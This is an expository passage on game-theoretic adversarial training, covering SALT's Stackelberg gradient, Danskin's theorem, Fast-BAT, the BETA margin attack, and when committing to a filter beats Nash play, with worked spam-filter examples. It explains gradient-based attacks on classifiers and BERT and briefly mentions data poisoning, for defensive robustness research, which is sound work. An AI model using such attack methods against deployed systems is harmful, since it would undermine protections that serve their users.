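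The problem already appears in a network with a single linear layer, two classes and one input $x$. The class 1 score minus the class 2 score is $ax+b$, and if each weight lies between $-1$ and $1$, then $a$ and $b$ can be anything from $-2$ to $2$. Suppose 60 percent of the data have $x=1$ and belong to class 1, the rest have $x=0.1$ and belong to class 2, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. With $a=2$ and $b=-1$, the network classifies everything correctly under attack, and its average margin loss is $-0.82$. The lowest possible average loss is $-1.42$, at $a=b=2$, but the network with those weights puts every input in class 1, so its adversarial accuracy is only 60 percent. The claim about accuracy is therefore false as stated, although the existence theorem still holds.

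Gao and colleagues also examined whether a robust network has to give up accuracy on unaltered data. They trained a small network with the margin loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 72.16 percent on unaltered images and 40.08 percent on adversarial ones. They then retrained it on unaltered images, allowing the weights to change by at most 3 percent. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to 75.41 percent, while adversarial accuracy was almost unchanged at 40.06 percent. In this case the learner could choose the network that was best on unaltered images from among almost equally robust ones.

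### The learner's full gradient

Zuo and colleagues work with text, where an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Their attacker instead perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. They want the network to be accurate on ordinary text, and they use the attack to make its predictions vary smoothly around each training example. For classification, they measure the effect of a perturbation by

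$$r(w,\delta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_w(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f_w$ now stands for the predicted probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart.

Let $\delta^K(w)$ be the perturbation that the attacker reaches after $K$ uphill steps on $r$ against a network with weights $w$. For one training example, the learner minimises

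$$F(w)=\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\alpha\,r\big(w,\delta^K(w)\big).$$

The weights affect the loss on the clean text and the network's response to the perturbed text. They also affect the perturbation itself, because the attacker computes it from the network. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{dw}=\underbrace{\nabla_w\ell+\alpha\nabla_w r}_{\text{direct}}\;+\;\underbrace{\alpha\Big(\frac{d\delta^K}{dw}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta r}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

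Zuo and colleagues call the sum the Stackelberg gradient. The direct term treats the perturbation as fixed, and standard adversarial training uses only this term. The interaction term is the rate at which the attack changes with the weights, multiplied by the rate at which $r$ changes with the attack. Benfield and colleagues left out the same kind of term when they required $\nabla_wC_L=0$.

### Unrolling the attack

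The hard part of the formula is $d\delta^K/dw$. Zuo and colleagues obtain it by differentiating through each of the attacker's steps, a method known as unrolling. They call the resulting algorithm SALT, for Stackelberg Adversarial Regularization. If we leave out the limit on the size of $\delta$, one uphill step is

$$\delta^k=\delta^{k-1}+\eta\,\nabla_\delta r(w,\delta^{k-1}),$$

and differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

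$$\frac{d\delta^k}{dw}=\big(I+\eta\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}r\big)\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{dw}+\eta\nabla^2_{\delta w}r .$$

The starting point does not depend on the weights, so $d\delta^0/dw=0$. At every later step, the derivative combines the weights' direct effect on that step with their indirect effect through all the earlier steps.

Written out in full, $d\delta^K/dw$ would be a matrix with a row for every number in the embeddings and a column for every weight. The learner needs only its product with the vector $\nabla_\delta r$, which it can compute by working backwards from the last step. Each step then requires the product of a matrix of second derivatives (a Hessian) and some vector $v$. Two ordinary gradients approximate this product:

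$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}r\,v\approx\frac{\nabla_\delta r(w,\delta+hv)-\nabla_\delta r(w,\delta-hv)}{2h}.$$

For each batch of text, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a small random perturbation $\delta^0$. It can't start at zero, because the two predictions are then identical and $r$ has no slope to climb.
2. Take $K$ steps up the gradient of $r$, cutting the perturbation back to the permitted size after each one.
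3. Work backwards through these steps to compute the interaction term.
4. Add the direct term and update the weights.

Zuo and colleagues say that this adds no significant computation, because a Hessian-vector product takes only two backpropagations, the passes through the network that compute gradients. But with a one-step attack, standard training needs roughly one backpropagation for the attack and one for the weights, so two more would double the number. Longer attacks need another two for each additional step. In their tests, one or two steps were enough.

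### When the interaction term is zero

A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows when a learner can safely leave the interaction term out. Let $F(w)=\max_\delta\ell(w,\delta)$ over a closed and bounded set of perturbations. If the loss is smooth and the maximum at $w$ is attained by a single perturbation $\delta^*$, then

$$\nabla F(w)=\nabla_w\ell(w,\delta^*) .$$

The right side treats $\delta^*$ as fixed, so it is exactly the direct term.

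The reason is easiest to see when $\delta^*$ varies smoothly with the weights and the attacker has a separate limit for each coordinate. If a coordinate of $\delta^*$ lies strictly inside its limits, the loss has zero derivative with respect to it, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by moving it. If a coordinate lies at its limit and the loss would still rise beyond it, a small change in the weights does not move the coordinate. Every coordinate therefore contributes zero to the interaction term.

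Danskin's theorem also covers Zuo and colleagues' objective, because the clean loss does not contain $\delta$ and the attacker maximises the same $r$ that the learner minimises. If the attack were exact and unique, the standard gradient would therefore already be the learner's full gradient. Zuo and colleagues argue that the zero-sum formulation does not account for the interaction, but their interaction term can matter only because the attack stops early.

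A one-dimensional example shows what happens in both cases. Let the learner choose $w$, the attacker choose $\delta$, and the loss be

$$\ell(w,\delta)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+w\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2 .$$

Without an attacker, the best weight is 1. The exact attack is $\delta=w$, which gives a worst-case loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12w^2$ and a best weight of 0.5. If the attacker instead starts at $\delta=0$ and takes one uphill step with step size $\eta$, then $\delta=\eta w$. The direct term is $w-1+\delta$ and the interaction term is $(w-\delta)\eta$. The table shows the weight the learner reaches with and without the interaction term, and the worst-case loss at each weight.

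| Attack | Direct term | Interaction term | Result with direct term only | Result with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, $\eta=1$ | $2w-1$ | $0$ | $w=0.50$, loss 0.250 | $w=0.50$, loss 0.250 |
| Too short, $\eta=0.5$ | $1.5w-1$ | $0.25w$ | $w=0.67$, loss 0.278 | $w=0.57$, loss 0.255 |
| Too long, $\eta=2$ | $3w-1$ | $-2w$ | $w=0.33$, loss 0.278 | $w=1.00$, loss 0.500 |

The interaction term moves the learner most of the way to the right answer when the attack stops halfway, but it does harm when the attack overshoots. The perturbation $\delta=2w$ then has no effect on the loss, so the learner chooses $w=1$, as if there were no attacker, and its worst-case loss is twice the minimum. The Stackelberg gradient is correct for the attack that the program runs. If that attack is weak, the learner can reduce its training loss by choosing weights that make the attack fail, but a better attacker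 will still succeed.

The interaction term also matters when the players have different objectives, even if the attack is exact. Suppose that only the attacker pays the transformation cost $-\tfrac12\delta^2$, so that the learner's loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+w\delta$. The attacker still chooses $\delta=w$. The direct term is $2w-1$ and the interaction term is $w$, so with the full gradient the learner reaches $w=1/3$ and loses 0.333. With the direct term alone, it stops at $w=0.5$ and loses 0.375. Brückner and Scheffer's games are of this type.

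*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) studies the general case, in which the leader follows its full gradient while the follower plays a best response. It proves that in a zero-sum game the only stable resting points of this process are local Stackelberg equilibria. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, they can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. When the follower also learns by gradient steps, the theory requires the leader to learn more slowly, so that the follower stays close to its best response. The paper also observes that many supposedly zero-sum problems are not, because practitioners add penalties or other useful terms to one player's objective. A learner should therefore check that the game is still zero-sum before relying on Danskin's theorem.

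### What SALT achieved on text

Zuo and colleagues tested SALT in 2021 by fine-tuning BERT-base, the smaller version of Google's language model. They compared SALT with FreeLB and SMART, two earlier methods that also perturb embeddings. One benchmark was GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as detecting paraphrases and judging sentiment. The other was Adversarial NLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another in examples people wrote to fool existing models. The table gives scores out of 100, with a dash where there is no result.

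| Test | BERT-base | FreeLB | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, development average | 81.5 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| GLUE, test average | 80.0 | 81.2 | – | 82.0 |
| Adversarial NLI, development | 46.8 | – | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The largest gains came on small data sets. On RTE, a small GLUE task about whether one text implies another, SALT raised accuracy from 63.5 to 72.9, though SMART had already reached 71.2. On one half of MNLI, a larger task of the same kind, SMART scored slightly higher than SALT, 86.0 to 85.8. Zuo and colleagues took SMART's GLUE scores from the earlier paper rather than rerunning it, so some of the 0.7-point difference in the average may come from other details of training.

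The translation results are better evidence, because they come from rerunning all the methods and, on the smaller data sets, averaging three runs. From English to Vietnamese, SALT scored 32.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 31.5 for SMART and 30.3 for the network trained without any attack. On a much larger English-German data set, the scores were 29.6, 29.1 and 28.4, in the same order.

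These results are old, come from a small model, and mostly measure accuracy on clean text. Even Adversarial NLI does not test the network against the follower in SALT's game. The people who wrote its examples were trying to fool other models and never saw the weights of the network that SALT produced, so a better score does not show that the network resists an attacker who has seen those weights.

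SALT reached a lower training loss than SMART on two GLUE tasks, and its translation scores held up under larger perturbations, while SMART's fell. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the learner's knowledge of the attack prevents perturbations from becoming too strong. The results could also mean that the learner found weights against which a one- or two-step attack works poorly, as in the example with the long step. Either effect would help accuracy on clean text, but only a stronger attack on the trained networks could show whether they had become more robust.

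### Implicit gradients for image classifiers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, applied the interaction term to image classifiers. They start from Fast-AT, a form of adversarial training that saves computation by having the attacker take a single step from a random point. The step uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every colour value moves up or down by the same amount before the program applies the limits.

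A small change in the weights almost never reverses any of these signs, so the derivative of the attack with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. The interaction term is then also zero almost everywhere, even though one step may be far from the best attack. The same is true of an attack with many signed steps if its starting point does not depend on the weights. Zuo and colleagues' criticism is therefore weak for the usual attacks on images. The attack still depends on the weights, but it changes in jumps, which the derivative leaves out.

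Zhang and colleagues replace the signed step with a smooth one. Their method, Fast-BAT, starts from a perturbation $z$ and lets the attacker minimise a linear approximation of its own loss $\ell_A$ plus a penalty for moving away from $z$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\ (\delta-z)^{\top}\nabla_\delta\ell_A(w,z)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|^2 ,$$

subject to the limits on each colour value. They obtain the derivative of $\delta^*$ from the conditions for a minimum, not from the steps of an algorithm. Write $g$ for the attacker's objective. If no limit applies, then $\nabla_\delta g=0$ at the minimum. This must remain true when the weights change, so

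$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}g\,\frac{d\delta^*}{dw}+\nabla^2_{\delta w}g=0 .$$

Solving this equation gives the implicit gradient. In general, the learner would have to invert the matrix $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}g$. Zhang and colleagues replace it with $\lambda I$, arguing that common image networks are nearly piecewise linear in their inputs and so have little curvature of their own. For each colour value strictly inside its limits, the result is

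$$\frac{d\delta_i^*}{dw}=-\frac1\lambda\,\nabla_w\frac{\partial\ell_A}{\partial\delta_i},$$

and for every value at a limit it is zero.

Unrolling works for any number of attacker steps but requires a record of them. The implicit gradient can be computed without this record, but it assumes that the attacker has solved its optimization problem. In Fast-BAT, the approximate problem is simple enough to solve exactly with a formula.

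The table shows the percent accuracy of three methods on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. Training and testing used the same perturbation limit for each network. Fast-AT-GA is Fast-AT with an extra penalty that keeps the gradients around each image aligned. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of ten starting points. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks.

| Method | Limit | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
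|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 8/255 | 82.4 | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 8/255 | 79.7 | 47.3 | 43.2 |
| Fast-BAT | 8/255 | 80.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 |
| Fast-AT | 16/255 | 44.2 | 21.8 | 12.5 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 16/255 | 58.3 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Fast-BAT | 16/255 | 68.2 | 27.7 | 18.8 |

Accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, so the lower figures under AutoAttack are closer to the true value. Under AutoAttack, Fast-BAT is about 2 points better than Fast-AT-GA at the smaller limit and less than 1 point better at the larger one. Its main advantage at 16/255 is on unaltered images. Each pass through the training data took 61 seconds with Fast-BAT, 75 with Fast-AT-GA and 23 with Fast-AT.

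It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the interaction term. Zhang and colleagues give this term a separate learning rate, and at the smaller limit their settings reduce its weight to about half a percent of what the chain rule gives. Fast-BAT also uses a different attack from the other two methods, which could explain part of the gain.

The tests on overfitting raise the same doubt. Training against a one-step attack can suddenly produce a network that resists that attack and almost no other, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Fast-BAT avoided this failure, but so did training against a two-step PGD attack with no interaction term. The network from two-step training was less robust than Fast-BAT's, with 41.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller limit.

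### An attacker who maximises errors instead of the loss

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, question whether the attacker should maximise the learner's loss. Both players care whether the network makes an error. The learner minimises cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class) because the error rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. A low cross-entropy guarantees a low error rate, but a high cross-entropy does not guarantee the attacker a high error rate.

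An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose an image that the network classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two perturbed images. On the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network still picks the correct class, although the cross-entropy is 2.21. On the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51, so the network makes an error, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

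Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker the margin loss:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\,\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta^*),y\big),\qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\big[f_w(x+\delta)_j-f_w(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

If the attacker finds the exact maximum, a positive value means the network makes an error, and otherwise no permitted perturbation can cause one. The attack, called BETA, searches separately for the best perturbation towards each wrong class and keeps the most successful. The learner then minimises cross-entropy on the resulting image.

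With only two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, the change makes no difference to an exact attack. The cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin loss. It increases with $m$, so the same perturbation maximizes both.

With more classes, the learner's and attacker's objectives differ, and Danskin's theorem no longer applies. The training algorithm still updates the weights as if the attack were fixed. This is harmless where every colour value has moved to its limit and stays there, because the interaction term is then zero regardless of the objectives. Otherwise, the update may omit part of the learner's gradient.

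Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. They tested each network at its best point during training and at the end, because robust accuracy often peaks and then declines, which is called robust overfitting. TRADES and MART are two other forms of adversarial training. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, across their attacks: a single signed step, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and APGD, which adjusts its own step size.

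| Training attack | Unaltered images, best point | Lowest under attack, best point | Lowest under attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

Training with BETA almost eliminated the decline, but the methods perform much more similarly if the learner can stop training at the best point. BETA also needs more computation than PGD for the same number of steps. With ten classes, it runs nine searches for each image, so ten steps require about 90 gradients, compared with ten for PGD. With five steps, BETA still needs about 45 gradients, and its best robust accuracy was lower than that of ordinary PGD training.

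BETA's results as an attack are more impressive. On nine public networks from other groups, accuracy under BETA was between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, which uses more steps and restarts. But an existing version of APGD that also targets particular wrong classes did at least as well as BETA on all nine. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for different objectives and describes BETA training's robustness as competitive on CIFAR-10.

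### Language models facing different kinds of users

In recent work on language models, the learner often can't simulate the follower by adding small perturbations. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, give testing AI systems for harmful uses as an example. The provider leads by deploying a model, and users follow by looking for ways to misuse it. Unlike the attacker in adversarial training, who sees every weight, a user may see only how the deployed model behaves.

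In their mathematical model, both players first see some context, such as the field in which the provider has deployed the system. The leader, which may randomize its actions, knows what each type of follower wants but not which type it is facing. It has to learn from experience how the follower's type depends on the context.

Balcan and colleagues prove that playing well against a follower can be much easier than predicting the follower's type, even though the obvious approach is to predict the type and then play the best strategy against it. If two types call for almost the same strategy, the leader loses little by confusing them. They define a measure of complexity that takes these losses into account, and prove that it determines the lowest total loss the leader can guarantee over repeated rounds. Their results are theoretical and do not involve training a language model.

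Wang and co-authors reported two applications to language models in 2026, both unrelated to the solvers for squared losses. One treats fine-tuning on a limited budget as a Stackelberg game in which the leader doesn't see the follower's type but can spend resources to learn it. The other uses a Stackelberg game to adjust the rewards that steer a model's answers while it is in use. In the general form of the game, the follower sees the context and the leader's strategy.

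## When the order of moves changes the solution

An email provider can publish its filter, hide it or retrain it every few hours, and this choice affects who moves first. The order of moves changes both players' losses in some games and neither player's in others.

### Zero-sum games and saddle points

In a zero-sum game, a learner who leads pays $\min_w\max_{D'}C_L(w,D')$, because the attacker sees the filter and does as much damage as it can. A learner who follows pays $\max_{D'}\min_wC_L(w,D')$. For any filter $w$ and any attack $D'$,

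$$\min_{\bar w}C_L(\bar w,D')\;\le\;C_L(w,D')\;\le\;\max_{\bar D}C_L(w,\bar D).$$

The left side never exceeds the right side, whichever $w$ and $D'$ we pick, and therefore

$$\max_{D'}\min_w C_L(w,D')\;\le\;\min_w\max_{D'}C_L(w,D').$$

This is the minimax inequality. It means that in a zero-sum game the learner never does worse by moving second.

If all these minima and maxima exist, the two sides are equal exactly when the game has a saddle point, a pair $(w^*,D^*)$ from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a pure Nash equilibrium. When one exists, the learner's objective value is the same whether it leads, follows or moves at the same time as the attacker.

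Smooth losses do not guarantee a saddle point. Suppose the learner chooses $w$ to minimise $2w\delta-\tfrac12w^2-\tfrac12\delta^2$ and the attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise it. The attacker's best response is $\delta=2w$, which makes the loss $1.5w^2$, so a learner who leads picks $w=0$ and the attacker responds with $\delta=0$. But if the attacker stays at $\delta=0$, the loss is $-\tfrac12w^2$ and any other weight is better for the learner. Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games every stable Nash equilibrium is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium, but this example shows that the converse is false.

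When the players' costs are not opposites, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions can differ even if there is exactly one Nash equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium inside the learner's action set, the direct term of the learner's gradient is zero, which leaves only the interaction term, the effect of the weights through the attacker's response. If that term is not zero, a learner who moves first can lower its cost by moving away from the equilibrium. By Danskin's theorem, the term is zero in a zero-sum game where the attacker's response is unique and exact. In other games it is zero only in special cases, such as when the attacker would make the same edits against any filter.

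### What commitment gains over simultaneous play

Let $(w^N,D^N)$ be a pure Nash equilibrium, and suppose that the attacker has a unique best response to every filter. Then $D^N=B(w^N)$, and

$$\min_w C_L\big(w,B(w)\big)\;\le\;C_L\big(w^N,B(w^N)\big)=C_L(w^N,D^N).$$

If the attacker always has a unique best response, a learner who moves first does at least as well as in any pure Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to the filter it uses in that equilibrium. This can fail when the attacker has several best responses. Suppose the learner has only one filter and the attacker is indifferent between two attacks, one that gives the learner a loss of 1 and another that gives it a loss of 5. The milder attack is part of a Nash equilibrium, but a pessimistic leader has to assume a loss of 5.

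The result also does not cover equilibria in which the players randomise, and committing to a pure strategy can leave the leader worse off than in such an equilibrium. Consider a version of matching pennies in which a spammer hides an advertisement in either the text or the image of each message, and the provider can inspect only one of them. The provider gains 1 if it looks in the right place and loses 1 otherwise, and the spammer's payoffs are the reverse. If the provider commits to inspecting the text, the spammer uses the image and the provider loses 1 every time. In the mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random with equal probability, and the provider's average loss is 0.

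The provider can fix this by committing to the probabilities and keeping each draw secret. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) cite von Stengel and Zamir's result for finite games. If the leader may randomise and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the best commitment is at least as good for the leader as any Nash equilibrium. Chen, Deng and colleagues warn that the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. A follower who consistently acts as if it had different payoffs can sometimes eliminate the leader's advantage.

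Randomising can also improve on a pure commitment that already beats the Nash equilibrium. In the table of strict and lenient filters, the learner's cost is 3 at the Nash equilibrium and 2 if it commits to the lenient filter. Suppose it instead commits to using the strict filter on a random share $p$ of messages and the lenient filter on the rest. The attacker's expected cost is $1+3p$ if it leaves its messages alone and $2+p$ if it rewrites them, so it leaves them alone as long as $p$ is at most one half. The learner's expected cost is then $2-p$, which is 1.5 when $p=\tfrac12$. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage of commitment with a game of the same structure.

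In finite games, this kind of improvement is always possible when the best pure commitment is not part of a Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove that if a leader who can also commit to mixtures does best with a pure action, that action forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. They exclude degenerate games, in which a pure action can leave the follower with several best responses. The result holds because a leader who would prefer a different action given the follower's response can mix in a little of that action without changing the response.

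But the best mixture may be fragile. At $p=\tfrac12$ the attacker is indifferent. If it estimates $p$ from an odd number of observed decisions, it will overestimate $p$ half the time and rewrite its messages. The learner's loss is 3.5 in those cases and 2.5 on average, which is more than with the lenient filter alone. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) proves that in games of this type the leader gets the full benefit of the ideal mixture only if the follower observes it perfectly. The learner can protect itself by choosing a $p$ safely below $\tfrac12$. With $p=0.4$ and 101 observations, the attacker misjudges the mixture about 2 percent of the time, and the learner's average loss is about 1.64.

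### Three orders of play for adversarial training

Gao and colleagues compare all three orders of play for deep networks. The game is zero-sum, with a finite sample of inputs that the attacker can perturb. Each leader makes a pure choice, but both players may randomise when they move at the same time. Writing $V$ for the learner's expected loss, they prove that

$$V_{\text{learner leads}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{simultaneous}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{attacker leads}} .$$

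The value of the simultaneous game lies between the two sides of the minimax inequality. The learner can do at least as well by randomising over networks as by committing to a single one, and the attacker can do at least as well by randomising over perturbations as by announcing one set of them.

In their introduction, though, Gao and colleagues list the games as learner first, attacker first and simultaneous, and write that the values decrease in that order. This would make the simultaneous value the lowest, which contradicts their proposition. Their example also supports the proposition. In it, the learner picks a row of a table to minimise the number, and the attacker picks a column to maximise it.

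| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | $-0.5$ |
| **Row 2** | $-1$ | 0 |

If the learner moves first, its loss is 0, because the attacker can respond to either row by choosing the column where the loss is 0. If the attacker moves first, it picks column 2 and the learner's loss is $-0.5$. In the mixed equilibrium, the learner picks row 1 two thirds of the time and its expected loss is $-1/3$.

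In adversarial training, the gap between 0 and $-1/3$ corresponds to what the learner gives up by deploying one fixed network when there is no saddle point. Gao and colleagues recommend research on practical ways to randomise over networks.

### One email with a penalty on the weight

The next example has a unique Nash equilibrium and costs that are not opposites. It is the game with a single email from Bishop and colleagues' model, with an added penalty on the learner's weight:

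$$C_L=(wx'-1)^2+0.96\,w^2,\qquad C_A=(wx')^2+(x'-1)^2 .$$

The email's feature starts at 1, its true value is 1, and the attacker wants a prediction of 0. Setting each player's own derivative to zero gives the best responses

$$x'=\frac{1}{1+w^2},\qquad w=\frac{x'}{x'^2+0.96}.$$

The Nash equilibrium is $w=0.5$ and $x'=0.8$, the only point that satisfies both equations. The prediction is 0.4, so the learner's loss is $0.36+0.24=0.600$ and the attacker's loss is $0.16+0.04=0.200$.

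A learner who leads substitutes the attacker's response into its own cost and minimises

$$\Big(\frac{w}{1+w^2}-1\Big)^2+0.96\,w^2 .$$

The minimum is at $w\approx0.411$, and the attacker responds with $x'\approx0.855$. The learner's cost falls to about 0.583 and the attacker's to about 0.145. The smaller weight gives the attacker less reason to edit, which helps both players. The table lists the learner's cost and then the attacker's for each combination of the two solutions.

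| | Attacker plays $x'=0.8$ | Attacker plays $x'\approx0.855$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash filter, $w=0.5$** | 0.600, 0.200 | 0.567, 0.204 |
| **Stackelberg filter, $w\approx0.411$** | 0.613, 0.148 | 0.583, 0.145 |

As with the strict and lenient filters, the Nash filter gives the learner a lower loss in each column, but an attacker who sees the filter decides which column applies. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) describes a contest where two players divide their budgets among several battlefields and the follower, like the attacker here, can gain from the leader's best commitment. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the Stackelberg and Nash solutions to coincide in that contest.

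The learner would gain nothing here by committing to a random weight, because the attacker responds only to the average of $w^2$, and for a given average the learner does best with a fixed weight. Leonardos and Melolidakis's theorem does not apply because the learner has infinitely many filters to choose from.

### Does a Nash filter have to be secret?

Suppose the provider deploys the Nash filter, $w=0.5$, and then someone leaks it. The attacker was already playing its best response, $x'=0.8$, so the learner's loss stays at 0.600. Disclosing a pure Nash filter doesn't change the attacker's best response when that response is unique. By staying with the Nash filter, the learner misses a possible 0.017 reduction in loss, but the leak doesn't increase its loss.

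Brückner and Scheffer make secrecy a condition for playing the Nash equilibrium, alongside rationality and uniqueness. They are right in the sense that a different filter may be better once the attacker can see it. But a failure of rationality or uniqueness can increase the learner's loss by an arbitrarily large amount, while disclosing a pure Nash filter does not increase it if the attacker was already playing its unique best response.

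Disclosure can even help when there are several equilibria. In the earlier game with a heavy-weight and a light-weight equilibrium, the players risked aiming for different ones. An attacker who sees the light weight will respond to it instead of guessing.

A learner who randomises must hide each draw but can publish the probabilities. In matching pennies, an attacker who learns the next draw raises the learner's expected loss from 0 to 1.

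The Stackelberg filter has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the attacker seeing it. If the attacker cannot see the filter and plays $x'=0.8$, the learner's loss is 0.613, which is higher than with the Nash filter. The Stackelberg filter has the lower expected loss of the two if the probability that the attacker sees it is above about 42 percent. When the learner is unsure whether the attacker will see the filter, a weight between 0.411 and 0.5 would do better than either.

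### Retraining without the penalty

Without the penalty, the learner's cost is $(wx'-1)^2$ and its best response is $w=1/x'$. A Nash equilibrium would then require $w=1+w^2$, which no real number satisfies. The learner still has a best commitment, $w=1$, with a loss of 0.25.

A learner who ignores the attacker and trains on the clean email also starts at $w=1$. If it then retrains after every attack, it moves away from the best commitment:

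| Weight | Attacker's response | Learner's loss after the response | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The next weight is 26, and the loss rises to about 0.92. Each time the learner retrains, its loss on the latest attack falls to zero, so the new filter appears to work until the attacker responds. Both players' costs rise from round to round. With the penalty restored, the same procedure settles almost immediately, with weights of 0.510, 0.499 and 0.500.

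A limit on the weight also restores an equilibrium, but the learner's loss there can be high. If $w$ may not exceed 10, the only Nash equilibrium is at $w=10$, where the learner's loss is about 0.81, more than three times the loss at the best commitment.

### Models in which the attacker leads

Liu and Chawla (2009), Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2011) and Chivukula and Liu (2017) modeled the reversed game, in which the attacker leads. Brückner and Scheffer objected that a real attacker would not disclose its changes in advance.

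In the penalised one-email game, an attacker who leads picks $x'\approx0.767$, and the learner responds with $w\approx0.495$. The learner's cost is then about 0.620 and the attacker's about 0.199. Leading lowers the attacker's cost by only 0.001 compared with simultaneous play, whereas following the learner would lower it by 0.055. Both players prefer the learner to lead.

Attacker-first models suit some other problems better. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, use this order for data poisoning, where the learner trains on data that the attacker has already changed. In a zero-sum game, the attacker-first solution is also useful when neither player announces a move, because it maximises the loss that the attacker can guarantee whichever predictor the learner chooses. Gao and colleagues interpret it as the best attack for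 someone who knows a network's structure but cannot see its weights. They prove that such an attack exists for networks of fixed structure, which earlier work with the attacker as leader had not shown.

### The speed of updating decides who leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) answer the objection differently in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* In their model, the slower player leads because the faster one has time to respond before the slower one moves again. If a spam filter stays in place for months, the spammers adapt to it and the learner leads. If the email provider instead retrains the filter every few hours while the spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's clicks that week depend mostly on the retrained filter, so a sensible spammer plans for the provider's reaction. The attacker then leads without having to announce anything, because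 the provider can see the change in the incoming mail.

They cite a real case from ride-sharing in which drivers moved first and the pricing algorithm followed. Groups of drivers sometimes switched off their apps together, waited for the algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had risen.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that the learner can determine the order of moves by choosing how often to update its model. They assume that the people supplying the data learn from experience, so that their average loss approaches that of the best fixed action. A slow learner can then approach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads by trying small random changes to its model and observing the losses that follow, without knowing the data suppliers' losses. If the learner is fast and always reaches its best response, play approaches the equilibrium in which the data suppliers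 lead. Both results hold in the limit where the faster player makes very many updates for each update by the slower one.

The learner may want to follow. In Zrnic and colleagues' linear regression example, people shift their features by a vector $\mu$ of length at most $B$ to raise their predicted outcomes. The features have mean zero and are uncorrelated with unit variance, and $\beta$ is the true vector of weights. Leaving out noise that nobody can remove, the learner's losses are

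$$\text{learner leads: }\ \frac{\|\beta\|^2B^2}{2(1+B^2)},\qquad \text{learner follows: }\ \frac{\|\beta\|^2m^2}{2(1+m^2)},\qquad m=\min(1,B).$$

With $\|\beta\|=1$ and $B=3$, the learner loses 0.45 if it leads and 0.25 if it follows. The people also do better when the learner follows, raising the average prediction by 0.5 instead of 0.3. In that case they move first and use only a third of their budget, because they know a larger shift would make the learner rely less on the features.

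In this example, the learner cannot control the size of the shift by leading. People who respond to a fixed model always use their whole budget, which also harms the learner most. The learner's best commitment is therefore its Nash equilibrium strategy. When people lead instead, they do at least as well as at that equilibrium, by the two-line proof with the roles exchanged. The learner also does no worse than at the equilibrium, because no other shift within the budget harms it more.

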